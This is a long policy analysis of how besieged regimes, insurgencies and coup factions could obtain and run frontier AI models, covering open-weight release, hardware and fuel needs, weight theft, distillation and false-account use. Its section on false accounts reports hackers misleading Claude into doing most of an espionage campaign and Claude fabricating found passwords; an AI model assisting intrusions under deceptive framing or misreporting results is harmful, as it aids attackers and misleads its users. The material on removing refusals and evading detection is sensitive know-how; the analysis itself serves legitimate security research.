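Stronger armies also want models that nobody else can switch off. A US national-security memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit the mission, according to Commey. It also directs them to ensure that no vendor can disable a mission system.

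There seems to be no confirmed case of an insurgent group running a large open-weight model for military work. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because downloading a model looks the same whoever does it, and a group that fine-tunes one in private leaves little for outsiders to find.

### Who gains from a release

Commey models whom a developer delays by keeping its weights private. The paper divides people into sophisticated adversaries, who may steal weights or find a foreign substitute; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, the many people who secure software. It then compares four policies.

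Suppose an actor finds a good enough substitute for a model at a constant rate of λ per year, so it waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to the actor, releasing it adds *q* × *e*^(−λ*t*) to what the actor could expect to have at that point anyway. Commey assumes an average wait of about 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. After a year, release therefore adds 39% of the model's value for the adversary and 50% for the defender. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so they gain nearly all of the model's value.

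Among desperate actors, a regime with spies and a patron resembles the sophisticated adversary, while an isolated insurgency resembles the opportunistic attacker. But they become more alike when the war will soon end. If the regime has only three months left, release adds 79% of the model's value, because the regime would probably not have found a substitute in time. For an insurgency that would wait an average of five years for a substitute, the figure is 95%. So the usual defence of open release, that serious adversaries would get the technology anyway, is weaker when a serious adversary has little time.

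That assumes the actor can use the model on the day it appears, but Commey also allows for a delay between release and effective use. If a regime needs nine months to get K3 working and has six months left, the release doesn't help it. A regime with two years left still benefits, but later, and an actor that finds a substitute sooner isn't affected by the delay.

The delay matters for defenders as well. For delays of up to nine months in the model, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the AI sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. Both groups can download the file on the same day, so the group with staff and hardware ready has the advantage.

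The table gives each policy's overall score (less negative is better) under Commey's starting assumptions, and how often the policy came first across 2,048 combinations of other assumptions.

| Policy | Score | Came first |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
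| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the competing effects, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, restricted access came first 32.3% of the time. Nobody has measured how long any of these groups takes to find a substitute. The model is most useful for showing which facts a developer would need before claiming that secrecy gains time.

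A short head start achieves little. Under the starting assumptions, a defender with a one-year head start has a 70% chance of putting protection in place before a sophisticated adversary has a substitute. If Moonshot had reserved K3 for defenders during the eleven days before it published the weights, that chance would have been about 7% under the same formula.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

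The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is the favourite example of people who support open-weight models. The company's responders wanted AI to help sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. A small state under cyberattack could run into the same refusals.

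Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover them all.

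Supporters of openness also worry about concentrated power. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, warns that a world relying on one model would have a single point of failure. He has a commercial interest in openness, since he also says that free AI should be great for chips. His concern about concentration is still fair, because a government that depends on a foreign company's model can lose access to it overnight.

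Restriction looks most useful against actors with no spies, no patron and little time. It does very little to stop a large state that can train or steal its own models. It also hinders defenders, as Hugging Face found. A compromise would be to keep refusals on hosted models but let vetted responders host their own unpublished copy. Commey suggests something like this for operators of critical infrastructure, though it would only help those that somebody agrees to vet.

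### Will strong models stay downloadable?

K3 alarmed officials in Washington. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that the Trump administration was debating sanctions on Moonshot, K3's developer, partly because officials believed the company had copied abilities from American models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the national-security risks of releasing frontier weights would soon be too severe without a major safety breakthrough. He predicted that the administration would make companies wary of using Chinese open models. David Sacks, also prominent in AI policy, called it unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon in this way.

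Making American companies wary would not affect an insurgency that already has the file. Chip controls might do more. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained K3 on American chips either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand, and Congress is considering bills to stop both practices. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. That shortage would slow the next generation of open models, but it can't stop a company from publishing weights it has already trained.

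The American and Chinese governments have both promoted open release. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly exclude open ones. The chair's statement from China's World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed international open-source development.

Companies may stop publishing the weights of their best models before any government makes them, because they have less reason to give away a model they can charge for. Alibaba publishes the weights of some models, but Epoch AI lists several of its strongest, including Qwen3-Max, as available only through hosted access. Meta published Llama, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a hosted model. Moonshot is also tightening its terms. The licence for its 2025 model only asked large commercial users to display the model's name, while K3's requires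 large hosts to negotiate.

If the releases stopped tomorrow, desperate actors would still have the models they had already downloaded. K3 would be as good at recognition, summarising and coding as it is now, which might be enough against an enemy with no AI or with old computers. Against an enemy using the latest closed models, a six-month lag would grow to 18 months within a year.

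## Running a large model under siege: chips, power, people and data

Downloading the weights meets only the first of the four conditions. Suppose a besieged government has a copy of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. The model has one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them to process each token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

### Fitting the model into memory

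A model's size in bytes is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a trillion parameters need 2,000 GB. Moonshot trained K2.6 to work with four bits per parameter, which stores each number less precisely but cuts the total to 500 GB. At four bits, the French open-weight model Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, would need 525 GB.

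The real files are bigger, partly because some layers store numbers at higher precision. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, reports in its guide *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* that the model takes up 594 GB on disk and about 640 GB once loaded. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives about 610 GB for the French model.

The server also needs working memory for the text in each request, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of requests. The guide uses a single Nvidia DGX H200 server with eight chips of 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in all. By the guide's account, about 450 GB of this is left for working memory. Its own safety margin brings that closer to 390 GB, but one server is still enough.

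Other chips work too. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* lists four AMD MI300X chips as a supported set-up. For an earlier model of the same size, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H20s, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. Kimi K3 needs more chips. Its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64, but a published recipe runs it on two H200 servers with 16 chips in total.

### How many agents one server can run

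SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports how fast one H200 server runs the four-bit model. Each request contained about 8,000 tokens and received an answer of about 1,000. The last column below multiplies the first two, which slightly overstates the output because it ignores the pause before each answer.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
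|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 365 |
| 16 | 47 | 746 |
| 64 | 17 | 1,067 |

Lambda, a company that rents out AI hardware, measured 1,408 tokens per second on a newer server with eight B200 chips handling 32 requests at once. The two results are close enough to trust as rough figures.

One H200 server can keep 64 agents writing at about 12 words a second each. If agents spend half their time waiting for a search or a program to finish, it could serve about 128. But an agent that works for hours builds up far more than 8,000 tokens of text, and long texts make the server much slower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that in late 2025 the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. With long case files, the besieged government might be able to run only a handful of agents.

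Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on one internal platform in 2026. At 64 agents per server, matching that would take about 470 servers, or 3,750 chips, almost as many as the 3,800 Mistral used to train Large 4. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's agents run on different models and some may be idle much of the time.

A besieged staff may find the server more useful for reading than for writing. In the SemiAnalysis test it read eight tokens for each one it wrote, or about 540 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so matching the server would take about 4,500 people. For a government with a backlog of intercepted messages and few analysts, that is a big gain even if the model misinterprets some of them.

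### Electricity and heat

A DGX H200 server draws up to about 10.2 kW and turns nearly all of it into heat, about as much as seven room heaters produce. An air conditioner that moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity adds 3.4 kW. The total is 13.6 kW, or about 326 kWh a day, and a diesel generator burns roughly 100 litres to supply it. A battle tank carries about 1,200 litres, enough to run the server for 12 days. An army that still has tanks can spare that fuel if it thinks the server is useful.

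By the same calculation, 470 servers would need 6.4 MW and about 46,000 litres of fuel a day, more than a typical road tanker holds. A government that can't get food convoys into its capital won't be able to bring in that much fuel every day.

### Using, fine-tuning and training a model

Everything so far concerns inference. One server covers this for a headquarters, and a few cover it for a small army.

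Fine-tuning on the government's own battlefield records is limited more by memory than by time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 32 billion active parameters and 100 million tokens of reports and radio transcripts, that comes to about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. SemiAnalysis lists the H200's rated speed as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Eight H200s running at 40% of that speed would finish in less than two hours, and even at 4% they would finish within a day.

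But changing all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also stores a correction and some running averages for each one. For K2.6, that is 16,000 GB, or 15 servers. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The weights are stored in large tables, and K2.6 has an internal width of 7,168, so changing a square table of that width means learning 7,168² ≈ 51 million numbers. The add-on for that table is the product of two smaller tables, one 7,168 by 16 and the other 16 by 7,168. Together they hold about 229,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many. A skilled engineer could probably train K2.6 this way on one server, or on two to be safe.

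Often the government wouldn't need to fine-tune the model, since its staff could paste the relevant reports into the prompt. This would also make it easier to remove a report that turns out to be false.

More training can improve a model a lot. Mistral reports that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on a test of command-line work from 28% to 41%. But Mistral had a large cluster and tasks that a computer can mark automatically, whereas no program can assess whether a besieged staff's plan for an ambush was a good idea.

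Training a new model from scratch is out of the question. If the training text runs to 15 trillion tokens, the same rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one server about 29 years. With 3,800 chips of the same type, it would take about three weeks, plus time for the failed runs and experiments beforehand. A besieged government could hardly gather and power that many chips in one place.

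### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Smuggling enough chips to run a model is much easier than smuggling enough to train one. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled or rented chips, thousands of chips got past American controls. Our government needs only eight, and it may not have to smuggle any, because a university, bank or oil company in the capital might already own a suitable server that soldiers can seize.

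Transformer describes two American bills aimed at these routes. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips, which could expose a smuggled server but would presumably do little about older chips already in circulation. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting American cloud computers. Transformer questions the point of banning exports if the buyers can rent the same chips, and the same reasoning applies to a sanctioned regime that rents through a front company.

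Renting is cheap. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs a large cloud company $1.41 an hour to own and run, or about $270 a day for eight. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written for hosted access to Large 4, according to Lautier. At those prices, the traffic that one H200 server could handle would cost about $700 a day, less than many armies spend on a single guided shell. A regime that can't open an account or move money abroad would pay middlemen more, but even ten times that price is affordable.

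An enemy can't easily bomb computers in another country, which is why Ukraine keeps Delta's servers abroad. But Ukraine's hosts are friendly. A host that discovers its customer is a sanctioned regime can cut off access in the middle of a battle, and the enemy's diplomats will be urging it to.

### Bombs, blackouts and internet shutdowns

A single server is hard to find because it fits in a cellar and draws about as much power as a restaurant kitchen. It weighs around 130 kg, so a few people can move it by van, and the weights can be copied onto a pocket-sized drive. Large data centres are much easier to find because they have rows of cooling units and heavy power lines, and they stay in one place. Iran's drones hit a Saudi pipeline despite the Gulf's expensive air defences, and a data centre would be no harder to hit.

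Spreading servers out helps a lot if each one holds a complete model. Suppose the government has five servers in separate buildings, and each has a 20% chance of being destroyed in a given month. On average four survive the month, and the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3,000. These odds assume the strikes are independent, but an enemy who finds one server may learn how to recognise the rest, or capture an engineer who knows the addresses.

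A model split across machines loses this advantage. If K3 runs on two servers, each with the same 20% risk, it has a 64% chance of running all month, because losing either server stops it. Putting the servers in different buildings makes this worse, since they have to exchange data constantly over a very fast link. A government that expects air strikes might therefore choose a weaker model that fits on one server.

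Power fails early in many sieges. Mariupol lost electricity, water and heating within about a week of Russia's invasion in 2022. In October 2023, Gaza's only power plant ran out of fuel two days after Israel announced a full siege. A server can run on a generator during a blackout, but the generator needs diesel that hospitals, water pumps and vehicles also need. The server's users, spread over many sites, also need power for their radios and screens.

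A model on a local server needs no internet connection, so an internet shutdown affects it much less than hosted access. In late October 2023, Gaza lost nearly all phone and internet service, which would have cut off hosted AI. Governments also impose shutdowns themselves. In November 2019, Iran blocked most access to the outside internet for about a week during protests but kept its domestic network running. A regime that did this could still use its own server from any ministry on the domestic network.

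But it would need to have downloaded the model in time. The Discoverer guide allows two to four hours for the download at a supercomputing centre. At 10 megabits per second, a more likely speed in a damaged city, downloading the 594 GB would take five and a half days without interruptions. The brigades would still need a connection to send reports to the server and receive answers, and Ukraine relied on Starlink for that connection.

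### Engineers and records

A few people can set up the server. The Discoverer guide explains how to install exact versions of the software, download the weights, start the server with the right settings and spend 30 to 90 minutes tuning it. An engineer who had done this before could probably have it answering questions within a few days.

But the guide was written for a centre with working drivers, a job scheduler and an internet connection for downloading missing software. It also lists the 16-bit version as taking up 2,000 GB on disk but only 550 GB in memory, which can't be right for the same weights. An experienced engineer would notice the mistake at once, but a conscripted student might lose days trying to make the larger version fit. Hardware failures are worse, because a sanctioned regime can't order spare parts from Nvidia.

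Connecting the model to the army's radio intercepts, maps and firing units takes far more people. Scout AI had 34 employees when it was building its command system, and it was not under siege. Engineers also have skills that let them leave, and many will have gone before the siege begins.

The records themselves may be as scattered and outdated as some of the American military's. They may also be false in a regime whose officers report what their superiors want to hear. If brigades claim tanks they never destroyed, a model trained on their reports will learn those claims as fact. A separate test set like the Avengers team's would catch such errors only if somebody labelled it honestly, which a desperate leader may not reward.

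### Which condition fails first

Commey points out that tasks done at the same time take as long as the slowest one, while the times for tasks done in sequence add up. Suppose the regime needs four months to smuggle in a server, one month to find engineers and a week to find a generator. It can do all three at once, so it is ready to install the model after four months. Installing the model takes another two weeks and fitting it to the army takes five months, for a total of nine and a half months. If the regime already owns a server, the total falls to six and a half months.

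On these invented but plausible numbers, a regime with eight months of food succeeds only if it had the server before the siege. In both cases, fitting the model to the army's work takes longest. So a besieged regime can usually run a large model but lacks the time, people and clean data to make it useful to its army. It can save time by choosing a modest task. Translating and sorting intercepted messages requires little more than a way to feed them into the model, while planning artillery fire requires accurate positions for every unit.

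An insurgency is likely to fail earlier, when it tries to run the model. It may have the money for a server and the diesel to power it, but a group that moves every few nights would have to carry 130 kg of delicate equipment as well as the generator. An insurgency that holds a city is in much the same position as a besieged regime, though with fewer engineers. Without a city, it would do better to use a model hosted by someone else, which works until the host notices or the network fails.

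A coup faction runs out of time first, even if its signals units already have a server. Plotters could prepare the model months in advance, but then more people would know about the plot.

### When the same ability fits on smaller machines

The hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, and this helps insurgencies most. In Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, several of the biggest open models barely beat a much smaller one, or lost to it:

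| Model | Parameters | Score on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 42 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 1.6 trillion | 36 |

GLM-5.3-Flash would take up about 190 GB if it used the same storage per parameter as K2.6. That would fit on two H200 chips instead of eight and cut the power needed to around 2.5 kW before cooling, which a portable generator can supply. The model would also fit in the memory of a desktop computer that fighters can carry in a rucksack, such as the 512 GB Mac Studio that Lautier mentions, although a desktop would serve far fewer people at once.

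Users can also shrink a large model after its release. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* is a version cut to about 422 GB by merging some of the model's parts, so that it runs on four H200s. According to its description, the full model's quality is higher, and anyone with enough hardware should use that instead. Lautier reports versions of Mistral Large 4 as small as 233 GB, but says nobody has published measurements of what they lose. Better software also helps, but less. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, which includes runs up to August 2026, speed per chip is about 13% higher than in its May figures at the same pace for each user.

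An index score may overstate the abilities of small models. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts, so it may do worse with a local dialect or an obscure type of radio than its coding scores suggest. An insurgency would have to test a model on its own material to find out.

If the trend continues, running a capable model will stop being the insurgency's main problem, but like the regime, it will have trouble fitting the model to its forces. Cheaper hardware does little for coup plotters, who are short of time. It also helps the insurgency's enemy, which can run more copies of a stronger model on the same chips. An insurgency gains most from a smaller model when the government it is fighting hasn't started using one.

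## Stealing a frontier model, or copying it through false accounts

An actor that relies on open-weight models is usually some months behind the frontier. To catch up, it could steal the weights of a closed model, train its own model on a closed model's answers, or use the closed model under a false name.

Theft gives an actor more than any other route. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that whoever holds a frontier model's weights can run and fine-tune it immediately, without doing any research. The thief still needs hardware, but as with a downloaded model, the developer can't cut off his access or stop him from removing the model's refusals.

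### Five classes of attacker

The usual framework for judging who could steal a model's weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. It sorts operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this structure in 2026 when they extended the framework to the know-how behind training.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
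|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 experienced people, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
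| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND also defines five security levels to match. A company at level 3, for example, should be able to stop most operations in classes 1 to 3.

The study lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories, with 15 methods in total, cover ordinary computer intrusion. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated or private networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and bribing, extorting or otherwise using people inside the company.

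To judge which class could use which method, RAND interviewed 32 people, including six national-security officials and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), then saw the draft scores and debated them, partly in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND used the rough centre of opinion instead of an exact average, and discarded ratings that known cases contradicted.

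Eight of the 38 methods were likely infeasible for attackers in classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5, which seems to leave 30 that some weaker attackers could use. But the imagined victim was an average technology company at level 1, and a method counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even with several steps left. Getting into an employee's email could therefore count as a success without giving the thief the model. The experts agreed more about the weaker classes than about states, so the scores are probably more reliable for most desperate actors than for China.

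The scores are for a single operation, but strong states can run many. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If each operation had a 2% chance of getting a laboratory's weights, a state that aimed 100 of them at laboratories would have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), while a regime that could manage only two would have about a 4% chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, because a laboratory learns from the ones it catches. Even so, a large intelligence service can fail dozens of times and keep trying.

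### Where a regime, an insurgency and a coup faction fit

A failing regime could probably fund a class 4 operation, since the budget is less than the price of three Patriot interceptors. Finding 100 experienced people is much harder. The operation also takes about a year, so a besieged regime with eight months of food would need to have started before the siege. Its best hackers would also have other work, such as reading the enemy's messages.

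RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in class 3, which is about the highest class an insurgency is likely to reach. Most insurgencies would be in class 1 or 2, with a few capable people and no team. Coup plotters have too little time to steal or copy a model unless they began months earlier, and a long hacking operation would add to their risk of being caught.

But both a regime and a coup faction control soldiers, and RAND's list includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. These methods are useless against a laboratory in California, but they could work if a developer had placed a copy of its model in a data centre inside the country or let the government run one on its own machines. RAND warns that companies find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose security services use the power of the state against them. An actor that seized the building would still need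 someone who could get past the encryption.

North Korea shows that a poor state can be good at hacking. RAND cites a defector's claim, made to the BBC in 2015, that the country spends 10–20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or roughly $400 million to $800 million. That would fund 40 to 80 class 4 operations, but the figure is old and uncertain. There is better evidence of what North Korean hackers have done since. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is more than the whole budget of a class 5 operation. American prosecutors have also described North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies.

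A poor, isolated regime can have a serious chance of stealing a model if it has spent decades building a cyber force, as North Korea has. North Korea isn't losing a war, so it isn't a desperate actor at present. A regime without such a force can't build one after its army starts to collapse.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

Judging by their published standards, the laboratories mostly aim for the middle of RAND's scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it first applied to a model in May 2025, is roughly level 3. It is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND level 2, 3 or 4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework lists security measures without giving them a RAND level. None of the three appears to have claimed in 2026 that it could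 stop a class 5 operation.

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check them. If they are accurate, an insurgency should fail to obtain a frontier model, though a determined state might succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top two levels of protection for training know-how may require government help and would change how a company works, for instance by restricting researchers' travel.

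Limiting how fast data can leave the place where a model's weights are stored would especially hinder a thief who needs the model quickly. RAND's benchmark for level 4 includes hardware that does this. Closed developers don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Copying that much data out would take about a day and a half at 100 megabits per second, but 144 days at one megabit per second. The thief would have to stay unnoticed throughout, and the war would have to last that long for the stolen model to affect it.

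### What is known of actual thefts

RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of the company's customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, since people outside the companies already had copies.

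There is no confirmed public case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026, according to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none seems to have published a reply since.

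The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national-security experts it consulted said that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks. A laboratory that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against theft by an insurgency, because a group that used a stolen frontier model heavily in a war would probably give itself away eventually.

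### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the stronger model many requests and trains a weaker model on the answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the technique isn't inherently nefarious. Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics use it in research. Developers object when a competitor does it against their terms of use. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation in early 2025. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs.

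The most precise public figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so a single account would not necessarily look odd.

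The American government then made the same accusation. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a White House memo in April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In July the president's science adviser said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

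In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Much of this traffic went through resellers that hide customers' locations. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. According to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly and has threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

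Some of the advisory's details don't fit its conclusion well. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and those two American models didn't come out until August and September of that year, so at most they could have helped with later versions of V3. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot was selling access to K3 by 16 July. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, it had about five weeks, which is enough to improve the last stages of training but not to build a model of that size. These problems don't rule out copying, but they make it harder to believe that copying explains most of what the Chinese models can do.

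### How much ability a copy gains

Distillation can work very well when the copier has the stronger model's full output. In their January 2025 report on R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When the researchers instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning. Developers of closed models usually hide much of their models' reasoning, which is why the agencies' advisory focuses on attempts to extract it.

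An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found copying much less effective. Human raters liked the output of small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Base models have improved a lot since then, but the coverage problem probably remains, because a model trained this way learns most about whatever its trainers thought to ask.

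A copier also can't collect answers that the stronger model refuses to give. This may be one reason K3 lagged further behind in hacking than in command-line work, though Moonshot may just have cared less about hacking.

Z.ai's newest open-weight model, however, presumably owes some of its skill at cyberattacks to Z.ai's own work. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Anthropic had let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could hardly have collected its answers in bulk. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, and those may have helped.

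A besieged regime could distil a small model itself. If 800,000 examples average 5,000 tokens each, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them would take about 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The H200 server from the previous section could do that in about three days at 40% of its rated speed, and the job would fit in its memory. Collecting the examples would take roughly 1,200 accounts at Anthropic's average of under 700 exchanges per account. A regime with a competent intelligence service could manage that, though an insurgency would find it difficult.

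Distilling a frontier model through false accounts would rarely be worth the trouble for a desperate regime, because Chinese companies have already done it on a much larger scale and published the resulting models for anyone to download. Distillation helps desperate actors mainly by making free models better. A regime would do it for itself only to get a small model that is good at one narrow job, such as summarising intercepts in a particular language.

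### Using a frontier model under a false name

An actor with a false account can use the full model without having to hide a server or train anything. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a small number of them. The hackers had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

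Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its story. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, asked why attackers would get so much more useful work out of these models than everyone else does. Others noted that the group used common hacking tools and had a low success rate, and that Anthropic gains when people think its model is powerful. The British tests described earlier make it more plausible that a 2026 model could act as autonomously as Anthropic claimed, but they don't show what happened in 2025.

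Even on the sceptics' reading, a hostile group used a leading closed model for a real operation until its owner noticed. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days investigating it and banning accounts. A regime planning a long defence can't safely rely on access that may end at any moment. Coup plotters need only a few days, and a false account is the only one of the three methods in this section that fits their timetable.

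The model's owner can also secretly give a customer worse answers instead of banning it. The American agencies advise developers to route accounts they suspect of distillation to weaker models without telling them, and to alter the answers they give to confirmed offenders. A developer could treat a hostile army the same way. An army planning an attack with a model it uses under a false name has to consider that the owner may know who it is and may be deliberately giving it some wrong answers.

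### Whether AI makes theft easier

RAND defined its classes in 2024 by the number of skilled people an operation needs, and AI can now do some of those people's work. The British tests and the Hugging Face breach both involved frontier models. Banks spend a lot on security, but the House committee says that in late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with an AI tool that ran on a weaker model, from DeepSeek. If ten people with a good model can do what 100 did before, some criminal gangs and insurgencies move closer to class 4.

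But AI is likely to help most with the 15 methods of ordinary computer intrusion. It helps less with the 12 that involve entering buildings or working through people, because they require agents, cover stories and time. A class 4 operation also has state resources that a model can't supply, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

The models that would help most with stealing a frontier model are themselves frontier models. A desperate actor would be attacking with a downloaded model, or with a hosted one that has its safeguards switched on, while the laboratory could defend itself with its newest system, perhaps an unreleased one. This helps only if the laboratory uses the system to look for intruders and fixes what it finds. RAND's 2024 scores should therefore be treated as out of date for the digital methods. The change since then probably favours the attacker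 against an ordinary company, but it's harder to tell whom it favours when the target is a laboratory.

### Buying from the thief

A desperate actor may not have to carry out the theft itself, since stolen tools have reached poor states before. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. It got few serious bids, and in April 2017 it published a batch of the tools for free. A month later somebody used one in WannaCry, a worm that shut down computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which, as far as anyone knows, had not stolen the tool itself.

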